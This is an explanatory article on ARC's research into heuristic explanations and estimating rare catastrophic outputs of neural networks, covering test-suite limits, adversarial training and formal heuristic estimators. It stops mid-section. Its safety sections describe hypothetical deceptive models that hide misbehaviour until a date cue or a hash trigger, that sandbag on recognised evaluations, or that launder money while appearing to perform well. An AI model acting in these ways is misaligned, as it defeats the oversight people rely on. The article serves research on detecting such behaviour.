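# Heuristic explanations and low-probability estimation as a route to worst-case assurance

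## Rare catastrophic outputs and why testing misses them

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a system will do something too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. Heuristic explanations are one proposed way to do this for neural networks. They are formal descriptions of a network's structure from which an algorithm could compute a best estimate, though not a proof, of how often a given output occurs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has pursued this approach since 2022. It hopes eventually to train AI systems until the estimated chance of a catastrophe is negligible. The goal is worst-case assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will not fail badly even with the least favourable inputs or internal network settings.

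### What sampling can measure

A neural network is a function that takes an input *x*, such as a passage of text turned into numbers, and computes an output *M*(*x*). The output depends on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them or more. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple kind of network called the multilayer perceptron. It multiplies the list of input numbers by a table of weights, applies a fixed function to each result (commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and repeats this layer after layer. Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for one input, but it is much harder to know what the outputs look like across all inputs.

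To ask how often something happens, one first has to settle which inputs count and how common each of them is. That is the input distribution, *D*. One also needs a catastrophe detector *C*, a program that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The expected value of the label is its average over all inputs, with each input counted as heavily as *D* makes it common:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,]$$

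Because the labels are only ever 0 or 1, this average is also the probability of a catastrophe.

There are too many possible inputs to compute *p* exactly by trying them all. Sampling (the Monte Carlo method) instead draws *N* inputs at random from *D*, runs the network on each and averages the *N* labels. The typical error of this average depends on the variance of the label, which is its average squared distance from the expected value. The average of *N* independent draws has one *N*th of the variance of a single draw, so its typical error is √(variance/*N*). Wu and colleagues use this to show that, for an output with variance around 1, a typical error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as much computation.

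If a label equals 1 with some small probability *p*, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is almost exactly *p*, so the typical error in estimating *p* from *N* test inputs is about √(*p*/*N*). For a failure with a probability of one in a million and a test of 10,000 inputs, the typical error is one in 100,000, ten times the probability being measured. The chance that the failure appears in the test at all is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. If the model is then released and used a billion times, the expected number of failures is 1,000. Estimating the failure rate to within about 10% would have taken something like 100 million test runs.

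*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions of queries a day.

Passing every test still gives the developer an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*, so zero failures in *N* tests bounds the rate at roughly 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the example, 10,000 clean tests bound the rate at 3 in 10,000. This bound is correct, but it is 300 times the actual rate and would allow 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

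*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight published test suites for AI models. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, can bound the failure rate at no better than one in 174. The largest suite, with 2,100 questions, can bound it at one in 701. A model that fails once in 100,000 times would pass all 2,100 questions 97.9% of the time, and reducing that chance below 5% would take about 300,000 questions. These figures assume that the questions are independent, so they overstate what the suites can show. Test writers often produce many variants of one template. If the variants come in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 between answers, the suite provides as much evidence as an independent suite about 29% of its size.

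Such tests are clearly useful for finding common failures, and Kaur does not conclude that they are worthless. A model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of completing AdvBench without a failure. The problem is rare failures, which will be most of what remains once a developer has fixed the common ones.

### Why rarity under test is little comfort

A failure rate of one in a million might be acceptable if every failure did a small, fixed amount of damage, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is concerned with a different kind of failure. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. This includes an AI engineering assistant proposing a device capable of killing everyone, but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. For catastrophic behaviour, the thousand expected failures are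 already too many, and there are reasons to think the real number could be much larger.

The failure rate *p* depends on both the network and the input distribution *D*, so the same network can have a different rate in use than in testing. If no set of inputs is more than *K* times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most *K* times the rate in testing. With *K* equal to 10,000, a failure that happens once in a million uses in testing could happen once in every hundred real uses. If people give the model inputs that the test distribution never produces, there is no finite *K* and no bound. Kaur describes an extreme case in which harmful inputs make up almost none of the test distribution and almost all of the real one. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton, a researcher at ARC, gives this difference between test and use, called distribution shift,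 as the main reason to care about probabilities below one in a billion, which are too small for even a billion runs to reveal.

Test prompts certainly differ to some degree from the inputs a model receives in use. Kaur compared two popular suites of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users. Nobody has published a large collection of what real attackers type, so we don't know how closely the suites resemble real attacks. ARC points out that users often find ways around a new model's safeguards soon after its release, which suggests that determined people find inputs that the developer's testers missed.

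A model might also behave well until it meets a cue that the tests lack. Hilton gives the example of a model that works out what year it is on every input. It does exactly what its developers want if the year is before 2032, and something completely different otherwise. The developers could try to catch this by changing the dates on the newspaper articles they give it, but a capable model may notice that the rest of an article doesn't fit the date. Researchers use the term deceptive alignment for the general case of a harmful system that acts harmless while it believes it is being tested.

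Cryptography provides a cleaner example. A hash function scrambles its input into a string of digits, and it is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. If a model misbehaved only on inputs whose hash begins with a long run of zeros, even a tester who knew this rule couldn't produce such an input.

Both of these are thought experiments, and neither Hilton nor ARC claims to have observed them in an actual model. There is more evidence for the weaker assumption that a model can perform differently because it has detected a test. Kaur cites work showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise. ARC adds that a harmful system may not need a cue. It could misbehave at random with a constant probability, low enough to go unnoticed in training but high enough to matter over a much longer deployment.

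### Adversarial training

Developers can search for failures through adversarial training. A red team (people, programs or both) looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, the developer trains the model until it no longer misbehaves on them, and the search starts again. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes this as a contest in which one side adjusts the distribution *D* to maximize the expected label and the other adjusts the model to minimize it.

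A good search for failures can give much stronger evidence of safety than passive testing. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten. One campaign that doesn't break the model is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a passive test for a one-in-a-thousand failure.

But adversarial training can't change a model until it has a bad input to train on. If every label in the batch is 0, the average is 0, and no change to the weights registers as an improvement. The 2032 model would go through every round unchanged as long as no test article convinced it. ARC lists the ways a model can still fail after adversarial training: users stumble on inputs the red team never considered, users with more resources than the red team deliberately search for bad inputs, or the system hides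 its bad behavior when it suspects it is in training.

ARC proposes asking the red team for a procedure that might produce a bad input, instead of a specific bad input. In the newspaper example, the testers don't know who will be president in 2032, so they fill in the name at random, along with every other detail they can't predict. If an article must get ten details right to convince the model, and each guess has a one in ten chance of being right, then one article in ten billion will work. No red team would ever see this happen, but the probability is above zero, and a method that could estimate it from the model's weights would give training a quantity to reduce.

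A rough estimate of the probability of a catastrophic action might be enough to tell a harmless model from a deceptive one. ARC argues that a catastrophic action is too complicated for a harmless model to take by accident, whereas a deceptive model that is extremely good at spotting tests will still, very occasionally, mistake a test for real deployment. If that is right, both models have tiny rates of catastrophic action, but the deceptive model's rate is far higher.

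A member of Hilton's audience asked why a probability measured on one distribution should be informative about a more hostile one. Hilton answered that any adversarial training faces the same problem, since somebody always has to think up plausible situations. That is fair, but the proposal only weakens that requirement, as ARC concedes. A deceptive model could misbehave only on one particular input that the red team cannot produce even by luck, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects somebody to solve one day. Drawing inputs uniformly at random would cover every possible input, but almost none of them would be realistic.

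### Worst inputs and worst weights

An average-case claim holds on average over some distribution of cases, while a worst-case claim holds for every case, including the one an opponent would pick. For neural networks, "case" can mean two different things, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion.

The worst case can mean the worst input to a fixed network. "This model fails on fewer than one in a billion inputs drawn from *D*" is an average-case claim about inputs, and "there is no input on which this model fails" is the worst-case claim. A low enough failure rate implies the worst-case claim. If the inputs are 100-bit strings, all equally likely, a single bad string contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the failure rate, so a model whose true failure rate is below that has no bad inputs. A low failure rate above that threshold constrains the worst input only to the extent that *D* gives that input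 weight, which is why ARC wants an adversary to choose *D*.

"Case" can also mean a setting of the weights, when the claim is about a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights. Such a method might be accurate on average over random weights, or accurate for every possible setting of the weights. Wu and colleagues prove a result of the average kind. Their method estimates one particular network's average over inputs, but their error guarantee holds only on average over random draws of the weights, so the method could be badly wrong for some networks. The conjecture in *Competing with sampling*, by contrast, covers all weights, including the worst ones that an opponent with unlimited computing power could select.

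The distinction matters because the weights of deployed networks are chosen by training, through many small adjustments that each improve the model's results. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, this process has optimised them "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us". A method that works on nearly all random networks might therefore fail on just the networks that training produces, and ARC expects that treating a trained model as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe. Even a method that was reliable for the worst weights would leave the question of inputs open, because it would return an average over whatever input distribution *D* its users had supplied.

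### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after running the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recalls that ARC soon had a reputation for being unusually theoretical among AI safety groups. The publications listed in ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* begin with work on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. In 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, by Christiano and colleagues, set out the problem of defining heuristic arguments. In 2024 ARC made estimating the probability of rare outputs a separate research problem, and Gabe Wu and Hilton tried the first methods on small language models. The next year ARC reorganised its research around a single target, estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does for the same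 amount of computation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reported in May 2026 that they had beaten sampling on wide random networks, and the same year ARC opened a public contest to improve on their algorithms. Christiano, who had left for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute, was back as executive director by July 2026. He still headed ARC that November, when Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as a recent addition to OpenAI's board.

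## Heuristic arguments and the search for a formal estimator

A network's weights and input distribution determine its failure rate exactly, just as arithmetic determines the number of primes below one billion. Nobody can compute the rate by brute force, so an estimate needs some other justification. A proof would establish the rate or bounds on it. Sampling means checking some cases and assuming that the rest resemble them. A heuristic argument starts from the definition of the quantity, as a proof does, and deduces what its value ought to be. When a step depends on an unknown relationship between two things, the reasoner treats them as unrelated.

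For averages, this means estimating the average of a product by the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) named this default in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Mathematicians had used it informally for decades, and Terence Tao had stated it in almost the same form in 2012. They wanted to turn it into exact rules that a computer could apply, as computers already can with the rules of proof.

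### Twin primes

A twin prime pair is two primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. According to the prime number theorem, a random whole number near *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one billion, ln *N* is about 20.7, so roughly one number in 20.7 is prime. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, the chance of both would be (1/20.7)² ≈ 0.0023, which would give about 2,330 pairs per million numbers.

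They are not quite independent, because whether a prime divides *x* affects whether it divides *x* + 2. If *x* is odd, *x* + 2 is too. Both are therefore odd with probability 1/2 instead of the 1/4 that independence would give, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. For two independent numbers, the probability that neither is divisible by 3 would be 4/9, but for *x* and *x* + 2 it is 1/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16 and the prime 7 a factor of 35/36, and larger primes have smaller effects. The product of all these factors is about 1.32, which raises the estimate to about 0.0031, or 3,070 pairs per million.

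Summed over the numbers below one billion, the corrected estimate gives about 3,425,300 twin prime pairs, very close to the actual count of 3,424,506.

The expected number of pairs grows without limit as *N* does, so the same reasoning assigns probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many pairs. Nobody had proved it by September 2026, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). Mathematicians have proved the weaker result that some gap between primes recurs infinitely often, and have been lowering the upper limit on the smallest such gap, which must reach 2 to prove the conjecture. Yitang Zhang put the limit below 70 million in 2013, and others reached 246 a year later. In the summer of 2026 Stadlmann lowered it to 240. Within three days researchers at Axiom Math had used her ideas in an automated theorem-proving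 system to reach 212, and OpenAI then reached 186 with GPT-6 Astra.

The heuristic argument fits in a paragraph because it uses only the relationships between *x* and *x* + 2 that people have noticed. A proof has to rule out every other relationship, including those nobody has thought of.

### How a heuristic estimate goes wrong

A heuristic estimate can be wrong by chance. The uncorrected argument predicts about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none would not be very surprising. An estimate can also be wrong because the reasoner overlooked some structure, and that error can be of any size. The same argument applied to pairs *x* and *x* + 1 predicts infinitely many prime pairs, again with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probability an argument produces accounts only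 for chance, not for overlooked structure. A tiny estimated risk of catastrophe would have the same limitation.

Their heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem works for exponents above 3 but at first fails for *n* = 3. The theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Treating "is a sum of two *n*th powers" and "is an *n*th power" as independent gives a 2.8% chance of any solution for *n* = 4, 0.14% for *n* = 5 and 0.005% for all larger exponents together. For *n* = 3 it gives probability 1, but with solutions so sparse that one expects only about three among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The real reason is that an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small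 solutions, there are therefore none at all, so the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

A similar heuristic argument predicts that *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴ = *d*⁴ has infinitely many solutions in positive integers, very far apart. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none, which Noam Elkies disproved in 1988. The smallest solution has *d* = 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the problems. They warn that this estimate deserves little trust, since without formal rules nothing stops them from favouring arguments that reach the answer they already expect.

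They also observe that mathematicians usually find a reason for a striking pattern. The expectation that such a reason exists is now called the no-coincidence principle. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 slightly more often than remainder 1 when divided by 4. The explanation is that primes counted together with their powers should split evenly between the two remainders, but the square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 more often. The even split follows from a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproven when Christiano and colleagues wrote. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the help of AI, as HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界* reported.

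### Deduction and sampling

If a program outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues concede that this evidence is more convincing than a heuristic argument, because no overlooked consideration could undo it. They object that it doesn't explain why the pattern holds.

They illustrate the difference with a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, each expected to be 0 until someone computes it. Suppose a thousand randomly chosen terms all turn out to be 7. A statistician would estimate the total at about 7 × 2²⁵⁶. Someone reasoning only by deduction would raise the estimate from 0 to only 7,000, the sum of the computed terms, and then look for the reason they all equal 7.

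A sampler could learn just as much by running the program on a fixed list of scrambled-looking inputs instead of random ones, so randomness does not distinguish sampling from deduction. Christiano and colleagues could not define the distinction formally, and ARC still has not, though it now calls deduced estimates "mechanistic".

Deduction has a practical advantage over sampling for rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling takes about 2²⁵⁶ runs, but a heuristic argument can sometimes do it in a few steps. For example, if the 256 output bits of the hash function SHA-256 behave like independent coin flips, any one input gives all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. The chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs gives all zeros is then about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

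### The estimator and its conditions

A proof checker is a program that determines whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. Christiano and colleagues propose an analogous program, the heuristic estimator *G*. It takes a formally defined quantity *Y* and any number of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and returns a best estimate of *Y*, written *G*(*Y* | π₁, …, πₘ). It doesn't generate arguments itself. A proof checker needs only one valid proof, but the conclusion of a heuristic argument can always be revised in light of other arguments, so the estimator has to combine arguments that support different estimates.

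*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating *Y*, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is treated as equally likely to be any value from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. An argument showing that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. Given all twenty such arguments, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

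The 2022 paper lists six conditions that a reasonable estimator should satisfy. Π stands for any set of arguments.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | $G(c \mid \Pi) = c$ | The estimate of a plain number is that number. |
| Linearity | $G(aX + bY \mid \Pi) = a\,G(X \mid \Pi) + b\,G(Y \mid \Pi)$ | The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate. |
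| Respect for proofs | If π proves $X \ge 0$, there is a π* such that $G(X \mid \pi^*, \Pi) \ge 0$ for every Π | After a proof that a quantity cannot be negative, its estimate is never negative, whatever other arguments arrive. |
| Independence of irrelevant arguments | $G(X \mid \pi^*, \Pi) = G(X \mid \Pi)$ if π* is irrelevant to *X* | Irrelevant arguments change nothing. |
| Repetition and rearrangement | $G(X \mid \Pi) = G(X \mid \Pi')$ if Π and Π′ contain the same arguments | Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing. |
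| Presumption of independence | $G(XY \mid \Pi) = G(X \mid \Pi)\,G(Y \mid \Pi)$ if Π gives no reason to relate *X* and *Y* | Without a known relationship, the estimate of a product is the product of the estimates. |

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to relate".

Even simple conditions such as linearity can rule out natural candidates for a formal estimator. One such candidate accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The products *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) all lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2 for each, and its estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the four products equals 1, so their sum is provably 1, and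 the estimator violates linearity.

Reconciling the presumption of independence with respect for proofs is harder. Suppose that *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that *Y* has a covariance of 0.9 with both *X* and *Z*. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and with these variances it can be at most 1. If nobody has computed the covariance of *X* and *Z*, the presumption of independence sets it to 0. The estimated average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. This default is wrong because *X* and *Z* both follow *Y* closely, so they must also follow each other. Setting their covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 gives a sensible estimate of 0.42.

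This repair works for pairs, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient version for relationships among many variables at once, so they judged their own best candidate, cumulant propagation, inadequate. They knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

### Spurious and cherry-picked arguments

Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the heuristic arguments mathematicians find convincing and rejects spurious ones. They have no definition of "spurious", so they use cases in which any large revision would be a shock. Suppose that an informal argument puts the value of *X* at μ, as the corrected twin-prime argument does for the number of pairs up to *N*. The estimator should then satisfy:

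$$\exists\, \pi \;\; \forall\, \Pi \ni \pi : \quad G(X \mid \Pi) \approx \mu$$

In words, one must be able to write the informal argument as a formal argument π that keeps the estimate close to μ even if an opponent adds misleading arguments. An estimator could pass any fixed list of examples by storing the answers, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a private set of test cases.

A standard heuristic treats the primes as a random set of numbers with the right density. This model misses the 32% correction for twin primes, so one might first prove some property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property. But this permits spurious arguments, because a person could reach any conclusion by choosing the property freely.

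Correct heuristic arguments can also mislead if someone chooses which ones to present. For example, a sum of a million terms, each +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern, is probably within a couple of thousand of zero. An opponent who presents only the positive terms, each with a valid calculation, can push the estimate to about 500,000. This can't happen with proofs, because each new proof narrows the range of possible values no matter who supplies it.

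A natural remedy is to let two sides take turns, one arguing for a high value and the other for a low one. Christiano and colleagues show that this can fail too. In one example, they take an infinite weighted sum in which a third of the terms equal 2, the rest equal −1, and the weights shrink slowly. Before weighting, each argument for a high value adds 2 to the estimate, while each argument for a low value subtracts only 1. Negative terms are twice as common, so the low side can use earlier terms with larger weights, but this doesn't fully make up the difference. The estimate therefore rises forever, although the true sum is finite. In another example, the estimate swings between −1 and 1 forever, even though the quantity provably lies between those limits.

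Christiano and colleagues reply that these failures seem confined to badly behaved quantities, and that *G* still gives a reasonable belief if nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. They acknowledge that if a subtler form of cherry-picking affected ordinary quantities, the goal would be impossible and the project would be in doubt. The condition about selection is demanding for ARC's purposes, because a developer who searched for explanations that make a network's estimated risk small would be cherry-picking, even without intending to.

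### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

The six conditions don't constrain the estimator enough. Christiano and colleagues report in the 2024 paper that Neyman had found an algorithm for Boolean circuits that satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs. The algorithm lists the constraints that these two conditions impose and finds any solution. Its estimates change when someone adds an uninformative argument, so it clearly isn't the kind of estimator anyone had in mind.

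The 2024 paper looks for a further condition in probability theory. A sensible forecaster who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. By the law of iterated expectations, the average of one's future estimates, given what one knows now, equals the present estimate. The corresponding condition on *G* is iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ contained in it,

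$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi')$$

In the square root example, the estimate is 90.5 after the argument about √101. At that point, the estimator should also give 90.5 as its estimate of what it will return once the argument about √102 is added.

A companion condition, error orthogonality, requires the error in *G*(*Y* | Π) to look uncorrelated with the estimate of any other quantity *X* made from arguments already in Π. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of *X* would improve the estimate of *Y*.

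The weakness of both conditions is that they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by having *G* recognise expressions of this form and return the required answer, without making it better at anything else. The conditions also give little help in designing *G*, because even their simplest consequences involve its code, which nobody has written yet.

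Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer *G* with an ordinary average over a distribution *D* of similar problems. They call an estimator accurate with respect to a predictor *X* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim D}\big[(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi))\,X\big] = 0$$

This means the error is uncorrelated with *X*, so adding a multiple of *X* cannot improve the estimate on average. Suppose that every problem has the form *Y* = 2*c*₁ + 3*c*₂, with *c*₁ and *c*₂ drawn independently from a bell curve centred on 0. The estimate 3*c*₂ has the right average, but it isn't accurate with respect to *c*₁, because adding 2*c*₁ would make it exact.

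Linear regression, the standard method for finding the best weighted sum of several predictors, always produces an accurate estimator, but the weights can be hard to compute. Christiano and colleagues considered the average product of *n* random quantities that jointly follow a bell curve. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the quantities into pairs. Four quantities can be paired in 3 ways, and twenty in 654,729,075. An argument can give the part of the sum that comes from some structured subset of pairings, which may be quick to compute even if the subset is huge.

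Merging two such arguments by regression requires knowing how many pairings their subsets share. Christiano and colleagues proved that finding this number is #P-hard, even for two simple arguments. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, and nobody expects an efficient method for that. The proof covers only merges that take a weighted sum of the arguments, but they conjecture that no efficient merge of any kind would be accurate.

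Approximate accuracy is easier to achieve. One can sample pairings from one subset, check how many belong to the other, and run the regression with the estimated overlaps. This works well unless the arguments nearly coincide. For example, merging two enormous subsets that differ by a single pairing would take exponentially long.

The other test case was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, one picks one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for all possible choices. The presumption of independence gives three quick estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole table. Combining them by regression is efficient and accurate, but the result can be negative even when the table has no negative entries and so can't have a negative permanent. This happens in a 3 × 3 table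 with a single 1 and eight 0s, because the row and column estimates are 0 and the regression subtracts a multiple of the whole-table estimate, which is about 0.008.

A much more natural merge for such tables is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-table estimate. This merge follows from a presumption of independence and never gives a negative estimate, but it fails the accuracy test, which the unreasonable merge passes.

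Christiano and colleagues considered the choice of *D* perhaps the greatest limitation. An estimate of one particular quantity should follow from the arguments about that quantity, and there is no obvious family of "similar problems" over which its errors ought to average out. They rejected accuracy for these reasons but had no satisfactory replacement. This doesn't show that a good estimator is impossible, and they still found it plausible that some further condition would single one out. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to the matching sampling principle, which is easier to test and, by ARC's own account, has produced many more concrete problems to work on.

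### Surprise accounting

A valid argument may explain very little. Trying every input, for example, can prove that a circuit always outputs 1 without explaining why. The 2022 paper suggested scoring an explanation π of a fact φ by log *G*(φ | π) − |π|, where |π| is the explanation's length. A good explanation is short and makes the fact probable. ARC developed this idea into surprise accounting, which it presents in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The total surprise is the surprise in the explanation plus the surprise that remains after accepting it, and the aim is to make this total small.

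An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a correctly called coin flip carries one bit. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns ones and zeros into a single one or zero. Suppose such a circuit has eight inputs and outputs 1 for all 256 ways of setting them. Its last gate is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two input wires carries a 1. Both wires come from the same earlier gate, but a NOT gate flips the value on one of them. Suppose also that each wire could have come from any of 16 earlier gates.

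| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| A check of every input | 256 bits | 0 bits | 256 bits |
| "The last gate is an OR" | 1 bit | 106 bits | 107 bits |
| "The last gate is an OR, and its wires carry opposite values of the same gate" | 6 bits | 0 bits | 6 bits |

Without an explanation, a circuit that outputs 1 on all 256 inputs is as surprising as 256 coin flips that all land on 1, which is 256 bits of surprise. Checking every input only moves those 256 bits into the explanation. Noting that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit to the explanation, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate with two unrelated wires outputs 1 three times in four, so the surprise left in the outputs falls to 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits. The full explanation adds 4 bits for the coincidence that both wires lead to the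 same one of 16 gates, and 1 bit for the NOT on exactly one of them. One of the wires then carries a 1 whatever value the earlier gate has, so no surprise is left in the outputs and the total is 6 bits.

The scores depend on what counts as an ordinary circuit. If the designer had been choosing among eight kinds of gate instead of two, the OR would have taken 3 bits to specify. There is no agreed standard for what counts as an ordinary neural network, and this arbitrariness is one of the obstacles to a formal theory of explanations. Surprise accounting also doesn't eliminate cherry-picking. In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues expect it to help people search for good arguments, because a long list of hand-picked calculations scores badly, but they note that a misleading argument could still mislead the estimator.

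### Between formal verification and interpretability

ARC describes its work as an attempt to combine two established ways of studying neural networks. One is formal verification, which proves properties of a network in a form that a computer can check without any person understanding the proof. Such proofs are difficult because they must rule out every exception. With ARC's support, Jason Gross and colleagues produced computer-assisted proofs that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, reach at least a certain accuracy on simple algorithmic tasks. For interesting properties of large networks, a short proof may not exist, and if one does, it may be impossible to find.

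Interpretability researchers try to describe in human terms what happens inside a network. They can accept a convincing but uncertain account, though their method can work only where people can understand the network's internal concepts. A heuristic explanation would be formal, like a proof, so a computer could process it no matter how strange its contents were. It would also be open to revision, like an interpretation, so it could be short even where no short proof exists.

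The first use ARC had in mind was mechanistic anomaly detection, which Filan (2023) discussed with Mark Xu, a co-author of the 2022 paper. The idea is to find an explanation of why a network performs well in training, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its good performance on a new input. For example, an AI financial assistant might be rewarded in training for good returns. If it does well on a new task by laundering money, its score looks normal, but the explanation based on sound investment would not account for that score, which would be a reason to investigate.

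These uses require a way to find arguments as well as an estimator, which only incorporates the arguments it is given. Nobody could write out an explanation for billions of weights by hand, so ARC hopes to learn one while the network trains, adjusting it in small steps in the same way as the weights.

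## Estimating rare outputs in small language models

Nobody can yet learn a heuristic explanation for a large network, but researchers can try cruder estimators on networks small enough for brute force to supply the right answers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two kinds. One kind searches for inputs that produce the rare output. The other models the network's internal numbers and never looks for such an input, which is closer to what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do. The search methods won. (Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, is not the Wilson Wu who led the 2026 work on random networks.)

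### The benchmark

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so a given input always led to the same output. They then chose a target token *t* and asked how often inputs from a distribution *D* make it the output:

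$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,M(x) = t\,]$$

This is the failure rate from the first section, with "the next token is *t*" standing in for a catastrophe.

The three models were transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, trained on web text and Python code. The eight input distributions produced strings of 21 to 34 tokens, with nearly every token chosen independently of the others. One produced hexadecimal characters, another produced Python code ending in a colon, a third produced English words, and a fourth filled in the blanks in a template.

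To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They kept tokens that appeared in between one in a billion and one in 100,000 runs, and normally picked 256 of these at random as targets. Each estimation method then had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so few that plain sampling would almost never produce a target. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and held back the other four for the final test. Results were similar on both halves.

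They scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

A perfect estimate scores 0. The score depends only on the ratio of *p* to *q*, so the same relative error gets the same score on a one-in-a-billion token as on a one-in-100,000 token. Underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4.

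An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each method's estimate *x* with *axᶜ* + *b* before scoring it. They chose *a*, *b* and *c* to minimize the loss, using the true probabilities of the other targets. Their baseline was the best single guess for all targets, which is about what the formula gives for plain sampling when it returns zero every time.

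### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that produces the target more often, then corrects for having done so. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability of input *x* under the original distribution and *q*(*x*) for its probability under the new one. Then

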